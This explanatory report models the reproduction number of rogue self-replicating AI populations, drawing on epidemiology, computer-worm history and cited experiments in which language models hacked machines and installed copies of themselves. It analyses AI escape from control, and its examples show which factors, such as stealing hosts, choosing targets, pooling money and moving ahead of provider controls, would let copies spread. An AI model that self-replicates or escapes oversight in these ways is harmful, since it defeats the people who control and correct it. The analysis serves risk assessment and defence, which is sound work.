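# The reproduction number of a rogue self-replicating AI population

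## What a reproduction number measures and what counts as a copy of an AI

A rogue copy of an AI is a running instance that no authorised person controls and that has the trained model, surrounding software and computing power it needs to act. If such a copy can get hold of more computers and start further copies on them, the copies form a population. The population's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new running copies that one copy starts before it is shut down or fails. The population can grow by itself when R is above one, but when R is below one it dies out unless new copies keep escaping. Nobody has yet seen such a population grow by itself, and Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, present their theory of AI populations as a prediction made before the event. Estimates of R therefore rely on models, laboratory tests and the history of ordinary computer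 worms.

Demographers first used the reproduction number to count offspring (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019, *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*). George MacDonald brought it into epidemiology in the 1950s to count cases. Epidemiologists distinguish two versions. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when everybody else is still susceptible. The effective reproduction number is the same average at a later moment, when some people are immune or have changed their behaviour. Vaccination lowers the effective number but not R0, because the definition of R0 assumes that nobody is immune.

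For example, in a 2018–2019 outbreak in Argentina of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass from person to person, each case infected 2.12 others on average before health officials stepped in. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as the basic reproduction number. After officials isolated the sick and had their contacts quarantine, the average fell to 0.96, though the virus was the same.

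For rogue AI the basic number applies while nearly all suitable computers are still free and no special response has begun. The effective number applies later, when hosts have become scarce or defenders are at work. Neither belongs to the model alone. Published estimates of R0 for measles run from 3.7 to 203.3, according to Delamater and colleagues, largely because people in different places and periods meet each other at different rates. A claim that some AI model "has an R of 1.5" is likewise incomplete until it specifies which computers are within reach and who is defending them. (The next section breaks R into those parts.)

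### Why one is the threshold

If we start with 100 cases and each generation is R times the size of the one before, generation n has 100 × Rⁿ cases on average.

| Generation | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 3 | 51 | 173 |
| 4 | 41 | 207 |
| 5 | 33 | 249 |

After five generations, 100 initial cases lead to about 33 cases per generation at R = 0.8 and about 249 at R = 1.2. At R = 0.8, the outbreak eventually ends after a total of 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 cases, including the first 100. At R = 1.2, the total keeps growing until something the calculation leaves out, such as a shortage of hosts, stops it. At R = 1, each case produces one new case on average, so the average number of cases per generation stays at 100.

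### How many and how fast

R does not specify how quickly new copies appear. Delamater and colleagues describe it as "cases per case" and warn against calling it a rate, since the new cases may come within a day or months later. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and its exponential growth rate, r, the speed. The two are related through the generation time T, the average time between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes. If every generation takes exactly T, then R = e^(rT). The population doubles every (ln 2)/r, a relation that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses.

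Suppose two rogue populations both have R = 1.2, but the first has a generation time of an hour and the second a month. Each doubles in 3.8 generations and needs about 50 generations to grow from 100 copies to a million. That growth takes the first population a little over two days and the second a little over four years.

Both populations have an R of 1.2, so they are equally far above the threshold of R = 1, which is the same boundary as r = 0. To bring R down to one, defenders must remove one copy in six before it reproduces. They have a month to do this in the monthly population but only an hour in the hourly one. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, point out that real generation times vary and generations overlap, and that early growth is typically faster than a fixed average generation time would suggest.

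### Why a growing line often dies early

R is an average, so even when it is above one, a single founder can be removed before it copies itself. In the simplest birth-and-death model, each copy has a constant chance per hour of starting another copy and a constant chance per hour of being removed, and R is the first chance divided by the second. A lone copy therefore starts another copy before it is removed with probability R/(R + 1), and is removed first with probability 1/(R + 1).

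Let q be the probability that the founder's whole line eventually dies out. Either the founder goes first, or it makes a second copy and both of their lines must then die out, which has probability q² if the lines are independent. So

q = 1/(R + 1) + q² × R/(R + 1).

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. Extinction is certain when R is one or less, and has probability 1/R when R is above one. More generally, Pellis, Ball and Trapman (2012) state in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* that a branching process, a family tree with random numbers of children, has some chance of surviving forever if and only if R exceeds one.

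A single founder's line dies out five times in six at R = 1.2 and half the time at R = 2. The whole population dies out only if every founder's line does, so the chance of extinction is 1/R raised to the power of the number of founders. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) describes this formula as standard in outbreak forecasting. At R = 1.2, the lines of ten founders all die out about 16 percent of the time. With the 100 cases in the table, the chance is about one in eighty million.

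As a result, an outbreak usually either dies out early or grows large. Thompson and colleagues simulated outbreaks from one case in a population of 1,000 people with an R0 of 2, and virtually every outbreak ended with either 1 to 20 or 700 to 860 people ever infected. For Andes virus, with an R0 of 2.12, over 70 percent of the outbreaks that Marziano and colleagues simulated from one case died out within 120 days without any countermeasures. The formula 1/R gives only 47 percent. The simulated share is higher because a few cases cause most of the infections, which a later section discusses.

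The extinction of one rogue copy's line is weak evidence that R is below one. Extinction is certain at R = 0.8 and 83 percent likely at R = 1.2, so observing one extinction favours the lower value by a factor of only 1.2.

### What counts as one copy

Epidemiologists count people, but software has no such natural unit, since the same model can sit unused on a disk, run in pieces across several machines, or run many times at once on a single machine.

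Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had to define a copy to score their tests at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking. They tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A complete copy had to include the weights (the numbers that training leaves in the model), the inference software that runs them, a harness (the program that lets the model run commands and act in steps) and the prompt with the instructions, all on a new machine. They scored a replication as successful once the new model answered requests, and had a stricter criterion for a replica that went on to launch an attempt of its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica on other machines, with weights, application code and runtime environment,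 but does not require the replica to be able to replicate itself.

R should count only replicas that are equipped to replicate further. Suppose each fully equipped copy sets up 1.6 working replicas on average, but half of them lack something they need to replicate. Each equipped copy then produces only 0.8 replicas that can replicate, and the population shrinks. Someone who counted every replica as offspring, but averaged only over the copies that can replicate, would get 1.6 and wrongly forecast explosive growth. Crawley and Tanaka rightly define the unit as an active AI system that can help to add further units. Copying weights or acquiring computing power adds nothing to the population until it results in such a system, so stolen weights on an idle disk don't count as a copy. A fully equipped copy that defenders catch within the hour does count, and it should be included in the average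 with zero offspring.

Whether a new instance counts as a copy depends partly on its resources. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2023 post by a researcher at ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, requires replicas to have roughly the same starting resources as the original, including some money and a machine with internet access. An AI that spends all its money creating one copy with none has relocated more than it has reproduced.

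The child need not be the same model as the parent. Air and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which could not transfer their own weights and so installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. In such cases the founding model affects only the first generation, and after that R is the reproduction number of Qwen.

Copies and machines do not always match one to one. A host is the computer, or group of computers working together, that runs one copy. In the Palisade tests, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model needed two high-end graphics processors, while a 27-billion-parameter model ran on one. If a copy has to spread its weights over several rented machines, those machines together make one host, and acquiring one of them does not add a copy until the rest are in place. A single data centre could also run thousands of copies, as in a scenario described in the ARC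 Evals post. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, so a copy that splits a task among twenty such subagents has not produced twenty new copies.

When one machine holds several independent copies, it can be simpler to count machines. Epidemiologists do something similar with the household reproduction number, which Vegvari and colleagues define as the expected number of people in other households infected from one infected household. Suppose the first copy on a stolen server starts seven more there, and the eight together spread to two more servers. R is 2 if we count servers. It is lower if we count copies, because most new copies only fill a server that is already taken, but both counts pass 1 at the same point. It would be a mistake to mix the two counts, for instance by dividing new copies by old servers.

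Some recent work uses similar terms for different things. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses R0 for the spread of rogue behaviour between AI sessions that are already running, as when one agent passes another a corrupted piece of text. This can make a whole system go rogue without creating any new copies. The "recursive reproduction number" in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the feedback of AI on AI research, which doesn't involve copies.

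### Autonomous replication, and why escape is a separate question

The worry about AI populations took its present form in 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) credits METR with the first proposal, in July of that year. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, to the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies, and cope with new obstacles outside the laboratory. Agents at the time completed only the easiest of the report's twelve tasks. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) divided replication into four domains and 86 tasks.

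By contrast, company policies have since given autonomous replication less weight. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

ARA is a threshold for an AI system, and passing it does not determine R. The ARC Evals post requires an agent to go from one copy to a few under favourable circumstances, then assumes that this scales to many. Meeting that requirement shows that an agent can produce copies. Whether each copy produces more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it also depends on the defenders, whom the post considers only in terms of "plausible" resilience to opposition. The post's condition that the agent earn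 more than it spends on upkeep and computing comes close to addressing R.

The post's analysis also begins after the escape, when the agent is already in an unmonitored data centre with access to its own weights and harness. Whether it broke out of a laboratory or was released on purpose affects how many lines begin, and R governs how each line then grows or shrinks. An observer who sees only a rising count of rogue copies cannot easily tell new escapes from replication. Vegvari and colleagues note the same difficulty with imported disease cases. Anyone who mistakes new escapes for offspring will overestimate R.

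At R = 0.8, one escape leads to five copies on average, counting the founder, and twelve escapes lead to sixty. At R = 1.2, one escape has a one-in-six chance of starting a lineage that persists in the simple model, and twelve escapes have an 89 percent chance of starting at least one. Halving the escapes to six through better security lowers that chance to 67 percent, while reducing R below one lowers it to zero.

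## The formula: acquiring computers, using them and being shut down

A copy that obtains 0.2 new hosts a day and runs for ten days obtains two hosts over its lifetime. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, applies the same reasoning to disease: somebody who infects β people a day and stays infectious for 1/γ days on average infects β/γ people altogether. A rogue AI might pay for a computer or break into one, so its formula has two rates where a disease has one:

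R = (paid acquisition rate + stolen acquisition rate) × mean lifetime

The split into payment and theft is original to this report, though the pieces are standard. The closest published model is Crawley and Tanaka's. In each interval, every unit in their population makes one attempt to add units. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. A fraction μ of the existing units also disappears in each interval. The expected population grows if κq is larger than μ, or equivalently if R = κq/μ is above one. Their model has no separate term for buying.

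*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* defines R0 for rogue behaviour similarly, as the number of handoffs a rogue session makes before it recovers multiplied by the chance that each handoff turns the recipient rogue. The paper estimates R0 separately for each deployment, because limited capacity and repeated contacts with the same recipients can shift the threshold. A benchmark of single steps does not measure R0. The same caution applies to every number below.

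### The two acquisition rates

For payment,

paid rate = (income − running cost) / cost of setting up a new host

with income and running cost per day. The set-up cost should include whatever money the new copy needs to get going. If income is below running cost, the paid rate is zero, and a copy on a rented machine will also lose that machine once its savings are gone, which raises the removal rate. (A later section looks at what a rogue AI could really earn and what computers cost.)

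For theft,

stolen rate = attempts per day × usable share × success per attempt

The usable share is the fraction of reachable computers that have the hardware to run a copy and that an intruder could break into. Success per attempt is the chance that an attempt on one of those computers produces a working copy. Brouwer cites a mnemonic for the parts of R0, "DOTS": duration, opportunity, transmission probability and susceptibility. Here, the lifetime is the duration, attempts are the opportunity, success per attempt is the transmission probability and the usable share is the susceptibility. Payment has no counterpart in the list, because infections do not spread by purchase.

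If a test measures success over all the computers that an AI tried, including unusable ones, the success rate already accounts for the usable share, and multiplying by that share again would count the same obstacle twice. One break-in may also give the AI access to several hosts, in which case the stolen rate must also be multiplied by the number of hosts per success, as in Crawley and Tanaka's κ.

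### Removal

A copy can disappear because somebody detects it and shuts it down, because the owner patches and reinstalls the machine, or because something such as a disk, a payment or the copy's own software fails. When these causes act independently, their daily rates add, and the mean lifetime is one divided by the sum. Suppose detection removes 6 percent of copies a day, patching 3 percent and failure 1 percent. The total is 10 percent a day, so the mean lifetime is ten days. Preventing every failure would lengthen it only to 11.1 days, while doubling the detection rate would shorten it to 6.25 days.

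Patching enters the formula in two places. A patch counts as removal if it evicts a copy that is already running on the machine, but merely closing the vulnerability the copy used to get in may leave it in place. Patching a machine that no copy has reached lowers the usable share.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the formula fit together. A copy earns $3 an hour and pays $2 an hour in rent, which leaves $24 a day. Setting up a new host costs $500, so the copy can pay for 24/500 = 0.048 new hosts a day. It also attempts four thefts a day. Twenty percent of its targets are usable, and 10 percent of attempts on usable targets succeed, so it steals 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 hosts a day. In total, the copy acquires 0.048 + 0.08 = 0.128 hosts a day.

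With a mean lifetime of ten days, R is 1.28, and with five days it is 0.64. R equals 1 at a mean lifetime of 1/0.128, or 7.8 days. At ten days, payment contributes 0.48 and theft 0.80, so neither route alone would bring R to 1.

For constant rates, Brouwer gives the growth rate as r = γ(R − 1), where γ is the removal rate. Here r is 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028 a day, so the population doubles in about 25 days. With a fixed generation time of ten days, doubling would take 28 days. A population descended from a single AI would still die out 78 percent of the time.

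The part of this R that comes from purchases assumes that a copy's savings survive after the copy is removed. At $24 a day, a copy needs almost 21 days to save $500, about twice its expected life. If copies pool their earnings, a copy's savings outlive it, and the average of 0.048 purchases a day holds. If each copy keeps its own wallet and the money is lost with it, only one copy in eight lives long enough to buy anything. The expected number of purchases per copy is then 1/(e^2.083 − 1) = 0.14, where 2.083 is the saving time divided by the mean lifetime. In this example, that lowers R from 1.28 to 0.94, so the population shrinks instead of growing.

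Delay in setting up a new host also lowers R. The host can't be used until the weights are on it and the software is running, and defenders may find it before then. Brouwer's model of a disease with a latent stage accounts for this by multiplying R by the share of new cases that survive to become infectious. If set-up takes one day on average and the removal rate is 10 percent a day both during and after set-up, 91 percent of new hosts become usable and R is 1.16. If set-up takes three days, the share is 77 percent and R is 0.98. The rest of the example leaves out the delay and assumes that copies pool their money.

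### Which inputs matter most

The table shows R when one input changes and the others stay put, starting from 1.28.

| Input | Starting value | R if halved | R if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 10 days | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Income | $3 an hour | 0.80 at most | 2.72 |
| Rent | $2 an hour | 1.76 | 0.80 at most |
| Set-up cost | $500 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| Theft attempts | 4 a day | 0.88 | 2.08 |
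| Usable share | 20% | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| Success per attempt | 10% | 0.88 | 2.08 |

In the "at most" entries, the copy runs at a loss, so it buys nothing. If it is on a rented machine, it will also last less than ten days.

Another way to rank the inputs is by how little each must change to bring R down to one. R falls to one if income drops by 19 percent, to $2.42 an hour, if lifetime drops by 22 percent, or if rent rises by 29 percent. Any one of the three theft inputs would have to fall by 35 percent, and the set-up cost would have to rise by 140 percent, to $1,200.

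Lifetime matters whatever the numbers, because it multiplies everything else in the formula. Income has such a large effect with these numbers because it is not much higher than rent. When the AI earns $3 an hour and pays $2 in rent, a 10 percent rise in income raises profit by 30 percent. If it earned $30 an hour and paid the same rent, a 10 percent change in rent would change profit by less than 1 percent. Errors in income or running cost therefore distort an estimate of R most when the two are close together.

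The three theft inputs are multiplied together, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect on R, and their errors multiply too. If we know each input only to within a factor of two, the stolen rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.64 hosts a day and R anywhere from 0.58 to 6.9, so a forecast that R is 1.28 would mean very little.

### Running out of hosts

So far this section has described the basic reproduction number, R0. As the population grows, a larger share of attempts to acquire computers reach machines that already hold a copy. For a disease, Brouwer writes the effective reproduction number as R0 × S/N, where S/N is the share of the population still susceptible. An outbreak therefore stops growing once the susceptible share falls to 1/R0. For the same reason, vaccinating a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population in advance prevents an epidemic.

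For rogue AI, only the theft part shrinks in this way. If s is the share of the originally usable targets that are still free and unpatched, then in the example

effective R = 0.48 + 0.80 × s

which reaches one when s is 0.65. Occupation or patching of 35 percent of the targets stops the growth. If theft alone produced the 1.28, 22 percent would do, because a patch does nothing to a copy's ability to rent.

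Rising rents can also limit the population's growth. In the example, an increase from $2 to $2.58 an hour would halt growth even if no vulnerable machine had yet been taken over. A small population would not move the market for computing power, but a very large one might. Rogue copies could also push down their own earnings if they all sell the same kind of work.

Crawley and Tanaka keep κ constant in their main model, which leaves out scarcity. They say κ should depend on population size where hosts run short. They also suggest a loss fraction that rises with the population where a larger population is easier to detect. Both changes lower the effective R as the population grows.

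After the peak, the population's course depends on whether defenders patch the machines they recover. If the machines go back into service with the same weakness, copies can take them again, and the population levels off at the size where new copies balance removals. If defenders patch each machine as they clean it, the number of targets keeps falling, and so does the part of R that comes from stolen computers.

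### Two kinds of host

So far we have assumed that all hosts are alike. Suppose instead that copies run on two kinds of host, servers with graphics processors (GPUs) and small devices, and that a copy on each kind starts the following numbers of new copies in its lifetime.

| New copies on | Started by a copy on a GPU server | Started by a copy on a small device |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 0.6 | 0.2 |
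| Small devices | 3 | 0.1 |

Servers alone have an R of 0.6 and devices alone an R of 0.1, so either population would die out by itself. When both are present, a server starts 3.6 copies in total and a device 0.3. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that counting the cases one founder causes does not give R when subpopulations differ in susceptibility. Epidemiologists instead use a next-generation matrix, a table like the one above in which each entry is the number of new cases of one kind that a case of a given kind causes. Each entry is again a rate multiplied by a length of time.

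We can find R by following the generations. One server leads to 3.6 copies on average in the first generation, then 3.1, 4.1, 4.5 and 5.4. The totals jump about at first because the mix is changing, but the mix soon settles at 26 percent servers and 74 percent devices. From then on every generation is 1.16 times the size of the last, which is the average over the settled mix: 0.26 × 3.6 + 0.74 × 0.3. Mathematicians call this number the spectral radius, or largest eigenvalue, of the matrix. It is the R that has its threshold at one. Here it satisfies

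R² − 0.7R − 0.54 = 0

where 0.7 is 0.6 + 0.1, and 0.54 is 3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1.

This population can grow only because servers start copies on devices and devices start copies on servers. When each kind is subcritical alone, the two grow together only if the number of device copies each server starts, multiplied by the number of server copies each device starts, exceeds (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36. Here the product is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so a 40 percent cut in either number brings R to exactly one. If defenders stop devices from ever leading back to servers, R falls to 0.6, even though each server still starts 3.6 copies. Brouwer has a similar example in which one type of case causes 1.2 new cases on average, but the outbreak dies out because the other type never leads back to it. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, warns of the opposite error with an example in which each of two types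 of AI agent leaves 0.75 successors of its own type and 0.5 of the other. An evaluator who counted only successors of the same type would conclude that both were shrinking, but R is 1.25.

The earlier worked example also has two kinds of host, rented and stolen. It includes rent of $2 an hour for every copy, but a copy on a stolen machine pays no rent and has $72 a day to spend on new hosts instead of $24. If stolen machines lasted ten days like rented ones, R would be 1.73 instead of 1.28. They may well not last as long, because their owners will want them back. If they lasted five days, R would be 1.20, and at 3.3 days it would fall to one.

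Using the matrix still requires a judgement about what counts as a new copy. *The Failure of R0* shows this by adding a made-up birth term and an equal death term to a simple disease model, which changes the calculated R0 without changing the epidemic. The same problem arises when an AI moves between machines. Suppose each copy in the worked example also transfers itself to another machine every ten days on average and deletes itself from the old one. If we treat the move as a transfer, R remains 0.128/0.1 = 1.28. If we count it as one new copy and one removal, R is 0.228/0.2 = 1.14. The population grows by 2.8 percent a day in both cases, and both values are above one. Values of R from different models are therefore comparable only if the modellers counted in the same way, although the models should agree on whether R is above or below one.

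### The threshold for computer viruses

The mathematics of spreading software is older than the worry about AI. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply epidemiology to computer viruses, in 1991. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, restate their equation as

dη/dt = β⟨k⟩η(1 − η/N) − δη

Here η is the number of infected machines out of N. Each machine can infect ⟨k⟩ others on average, β is the infection rate along each link, and δ is the rate at which owners clean infected machines. The reproduction number is R = β⟨k⟩/δ, and the virus dies out if R is below one. If R is above one, the infected share of all machines settles at 1 − 1/R, because cleaned machines can be infected again.

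*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) illustrates both outcomes with simulations of 100 machines. When the virus's birth rate was five times its death rate, infections rose and levelled off; the formula gives a plateau of 80 machines. When the birth rate was 10 percent below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and disappeared.

The theory helped explain why most viruses of the time were unsuccessful. IBM had monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years, and fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of known DOS viruses had turned up in a real incident there. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses that were below the threshold. Those that did spread took months or years to do so, which was slower than simple exponential growth. White and colleagues' explanation is that people mostly exchanged disks and programs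 within small circles, so a virus soon reached machines it had already infected. In their models, localised sharing can make growth roughly linear.

The threshold also applies to AI, since it only compares the number of new copies with the number removed. The restriction to existing contacts applies less well, because an AI with an internet connection can look for hosts anywhere, while a virus on a floppy disk could reach only the computers the disk was used in. Local groups of contacts would slow the AI only where its access depends on them, for example if it can enter only one company's machines.

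### Logistic growth of worms

Internet worms did not have to wait for anyone to share a disk. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red, a worm that spread among web servers in July 2001. If a is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, their equation is

da/dt = K a(1 − a)

The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve. Growth is exponential at first and slows as more attempts hit servers that are already infected. K is the number of servers that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start.

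Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the hourly attack traffic at one site and estimated K at about 1.8. At that rate the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes early on, and the worm had found most of the vulnerable servers before a built-in timer stopped it at midnight. When it started spreading again on 1 August, K was only about 0.7. The program was the same, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had dropped to a little under 40 percent of its earlier level as owners fixed their machines. In the formula for R, this corresponds to a smaller usable share with the same number of attempts.

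K is an acquisition rate, not a reproduction number. Staniford and colleagues assumed that an infected server stays infected, which was a reasonable simplification for an outbreak that lasted less than a day. Without removal, only the number of vulnerable servers limits how many infections each infected server causes. To hold R at one, administrators would have had to clean infected servers within an average of 33 minutes in July and 86 minutes in August.

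A model of an AI population that grows over weeks has to include removal. Staniford and colleagues also assumed that K is the same for every infected machine, whatever its speed or connection, and that the worm picks targets completely at random. Neither assumption holds for an AI population. An AI can check whether a computer is suitable before trying to take it over. If checking halves the attempts in the worked example to two a day, but every attempt is on a usable machine, the stolen rate rises from 0.08 to 0.2 and R rises from 1.28 to 2.48.

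Choosing targets also changes the shape of the growth curve in two ways that the formula R0 × S/N leaves out. Logistic growth slows early because copies that pick targets at random waste attempts on machines already taken. Copies that know which machines are taken could keep growing exponentially until almost no free targets remained, then stop abruptly. But an AI that chooses its targets would presumably take the easiest machines first, so its success rate per attempt would fall as the harder ones remained.

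Independent copies of one AI, with the same weights and instructions, might also converge on the same targets unless they coordinate or have some source of variety. The first version of Code Red had a bug that made all its copies work through the same lists of addresses, so it spread only linearly and never took many machines. If AI copies converged in the same way, multiplying one copy's success rate by the number of copies would overestimate growth.

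### Networks with hubs

Kephart and White's equation works well when all machines have similar numbers of links, but in many real networks a few machines have an enormous number and most have very few. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied viruses on such networks, with up to 8.5 million machines, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They found no threshold in very large networks. A virus could persist however weakly it spread, because it would eventually reach a machine with an enormous number of links, which would pass it on to many others.

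The virus persisted at a very low level, though. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's networks had six links per machine on average. If every machine had exactly six, a virus with an infection rate per link of one-tenth of its cure rate would have an R of 0.6 in Kephart and White's model and die out. In a network with hubs, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula predicts that it would survive on about 7 percent of machines, or about 0.25 percent if the infection rate were one-twentieth of the cure rate. This offered an answer to the old puzzle of why real viruses lingered for months on a tiny fraction of computers. Under the standard theory, each virus would have needed an R only just above one.

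Their later review, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, reports that the threshold is also absent in models where cured machines stay immune. The result therefore doesn't depend on letting cured machines catch the virus again, as their earlier model does.

Chakrabarti and colleagues found a threshold for any fixed network. The infection dies out if β/δ is below one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. This is the next-generation matrix again, with each machine treated as its own type. If a network consists of one hub linked to 100 machines, with no other links, the average machine has about two links but the largest eigenvalue is 10, so a calculation from the average would put R about five times too low. Large hubs can make the threshold very small, but in a real, finite network it stays above zero.

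How much of this applies to a rogue AI depends on whether it spreads through a fixed network. If copies can try any reachable computer, as Code Red could, the result about hubs does not apply directly. It is still relevant if one host gives access to many others, as an administrator's machine might. An AI that recognised such a host would target it first rather than reach it by chance, so the few well-connected machines could affect R even more than they do in the virus models.

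### Hosts for sale

None of these three models includes buying a host. In all of them, a machine must be vulnerable to join the population, the number of machines is fixed, and the virus pays nothing to keep an infected machine. A rogue AI that pays for its computers can run on perfectly secure ones, and demand from it and everyone else may lead providers to install more. But unlike a worm, it must keep paying, and a copy that cannot pay is shut down even if nobody has detected it. It also cannot use every machine it breaks into, because even the smaller capable AI models need far more memory and computing power than a worm. A later section covers which computers are large enough.

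Purchases limit what patching can achieve. If copies could acquire computers only by theft, defenders could always push R below one by patching enough machines. They can also do so in the worked example, because purchases contribute only 0.48. But if the cost of setting up a new host fell from $500 to under $240, with income, rent and lifetime unchanged, purchases alone would give an R above one. Even if defenders patched every vulnerable computer on the internet, the population would keep growing until defenders found copies faster or the copies' profits shrank.

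## When one average number gives the wrong forecast

In the simple forecast based on the formula for R, a population can grow if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. This forecast assumes that escapes have stopped, that conditions stay the same, and that copies neither help each other nor fail together. If any of these assumptions is false, a population can persist or grow with an R below one, or vanish with an R well above one.

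### Escapes that keep coming

Suppose that ten copies escape in every generation and R is 0.8. The first generation has 10 copies. They start 8 more while another 10 escape, so the second generation has 18, the third 24.4 and the fourth 29.5. The numbers approach

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

Every lineage dies out, but new ones keep replacing the old. At R = 0.9, the same ten escapes would sustain 100 copies. Defenders could halve the original 50 copies by halving the number of escapes or by lowering R from 0.8 to 0.6.

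A rogue population can keep growing even if each rogue agent leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as the authorised population it escapes from is growing. In Cadotte's source-and-sink model, the authorised population multiplies by a each generation, each authorised agent produces c rogue agents, and each rogue agent leaves b successors, with b below one. The rogue population eventually grows by the same factor a, and its size settles at c/(a − b) times that of the authorised population. Suppose there are 10,000 authorised agents and no rogue ones at first, the authorised population grows by 10 percent a generation, and there is one escape per thousand authorised agents each generation. If b is 0.8, there are 83 rogue agents after ten generations and about 3,900 after fifty.

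An observer who divided each generation's count by the previous one would get 1.1 and wrongly conclude that the rogue copies were supercritical. The count is growing because escapes are growing by 10 percent a generation, so faster removal would not stop the growth. Even if defenders caught every rogue copy before it reproduced, the population would still grow at the same rate, though it would be about a quarter as large. Only fewer escapes can end the growth, and they have to fall fast enough to limit the total number of rogue copies over all generations. Cadotte shows that this total is finite only if the total number of escapes is. If escapes fall from 10 to 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, the population shrinks towards zero, but the total number of rogue copies still grows without limit.

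The model holds a, b and c constant. It assumes that rogue copies never rejoin the authorised population, never run out of hosts and do not affect each other. Its results are average numbers. An authorised population cannot grow exponentially forever, but the standing population of 50 requires only a low, steady rate of escapes.

### Alternating rules and paired lineages

Cadotte also gives an example of two sets of rules that each wipe out a population when used alone but let it grow when they alternate. The same thing could happen to AI copies on two cloud providers, East and West. Under the first rules, each copy at West leaves two copies at East, and copies at East leave none. The second rules are the reverse. If 100 copies start at West, the first rules alone produce 200 copies at East and then none, while the second rules alone end the population at once. If the rules alternate, starting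 with the first, there are 200 copies at East, then 400 at West, then 800 at East.

R is zero under either set of rules alone, yet the population doubles every generation when the two sets alternate. The effect does not depend on R being zero. When Cadotte lets every class of copy leave at least 0.1 successors in each class, the population shrinks by 45 percent a generation under either set alone but still doubles every generation when they alternate.

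The important assumption is that the rules change in step with the generations. Cadotte proves that if each set of rules stays in force for at least two generations at a time, the population in this second version dies out, however the changes are arranged. Real copies would have varied generation times, so the changes seem unlikely to keep step with them by accident. That would be more likely if copies could tell which provider was about to tighten its controls and move before it did.

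His third case has two lineages that decline alone and grow together. In the earlier example of servers and small devices, each kind of host started copies on the other. Here each lineage produces only its own kind but reproduces better when the other is common, for instance because one supplies credentials and the other computing capacity. If the partner lineage has x members, each copy leaves

0.75 + 0.75 × x/(K + x)

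successors, where K is the partner's size at which half of the possible benefit is reached. Let K be 1,000 copies. A lineage of 1,000 without a partner falls to about 13 copies in fifteen generations. Two lineages of 1,000 grow from 2,000 copies in total to about 128,000 in the same time. But two lineages of 250 both shrink, by at least 10 percent a generation.

Testing each lineage separately would miss the danger, and so would testing both together in small numbers. Cadotte's equations leave out chance and competition for hosts. He chose the numbers to show that such growth is possible, not to match any measured AI system.

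### Cooperation and the minimum population

The ecologists Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver lived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now say a population has a strong Allee effect if it shrinks when it is below some minimum size and grows when it is above it. Crawley and Tanaka predict such a minimum for AI agents that work together.

In the paper's main model, all N copies make one joint attempt per interval to gain computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and if it succeeds, it adds κN copies. In every interval, μN copies disappear. R is therefore κp(N)/μ, which exceeds one when p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

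To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, but costs several times as much work as the level before. They also assume that useful work is proportional to the number of copies. Together these assumptions give

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

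where p₀ is the success rate at a tested population size N₀, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the minimum population:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, 16 copies succeed 10 percent of the time, growth requires a 20 percent success rate, and β is 0.035. The population then needs a minimum of about 463 copies to grow.

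| Copies working together | Chance of success | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 |
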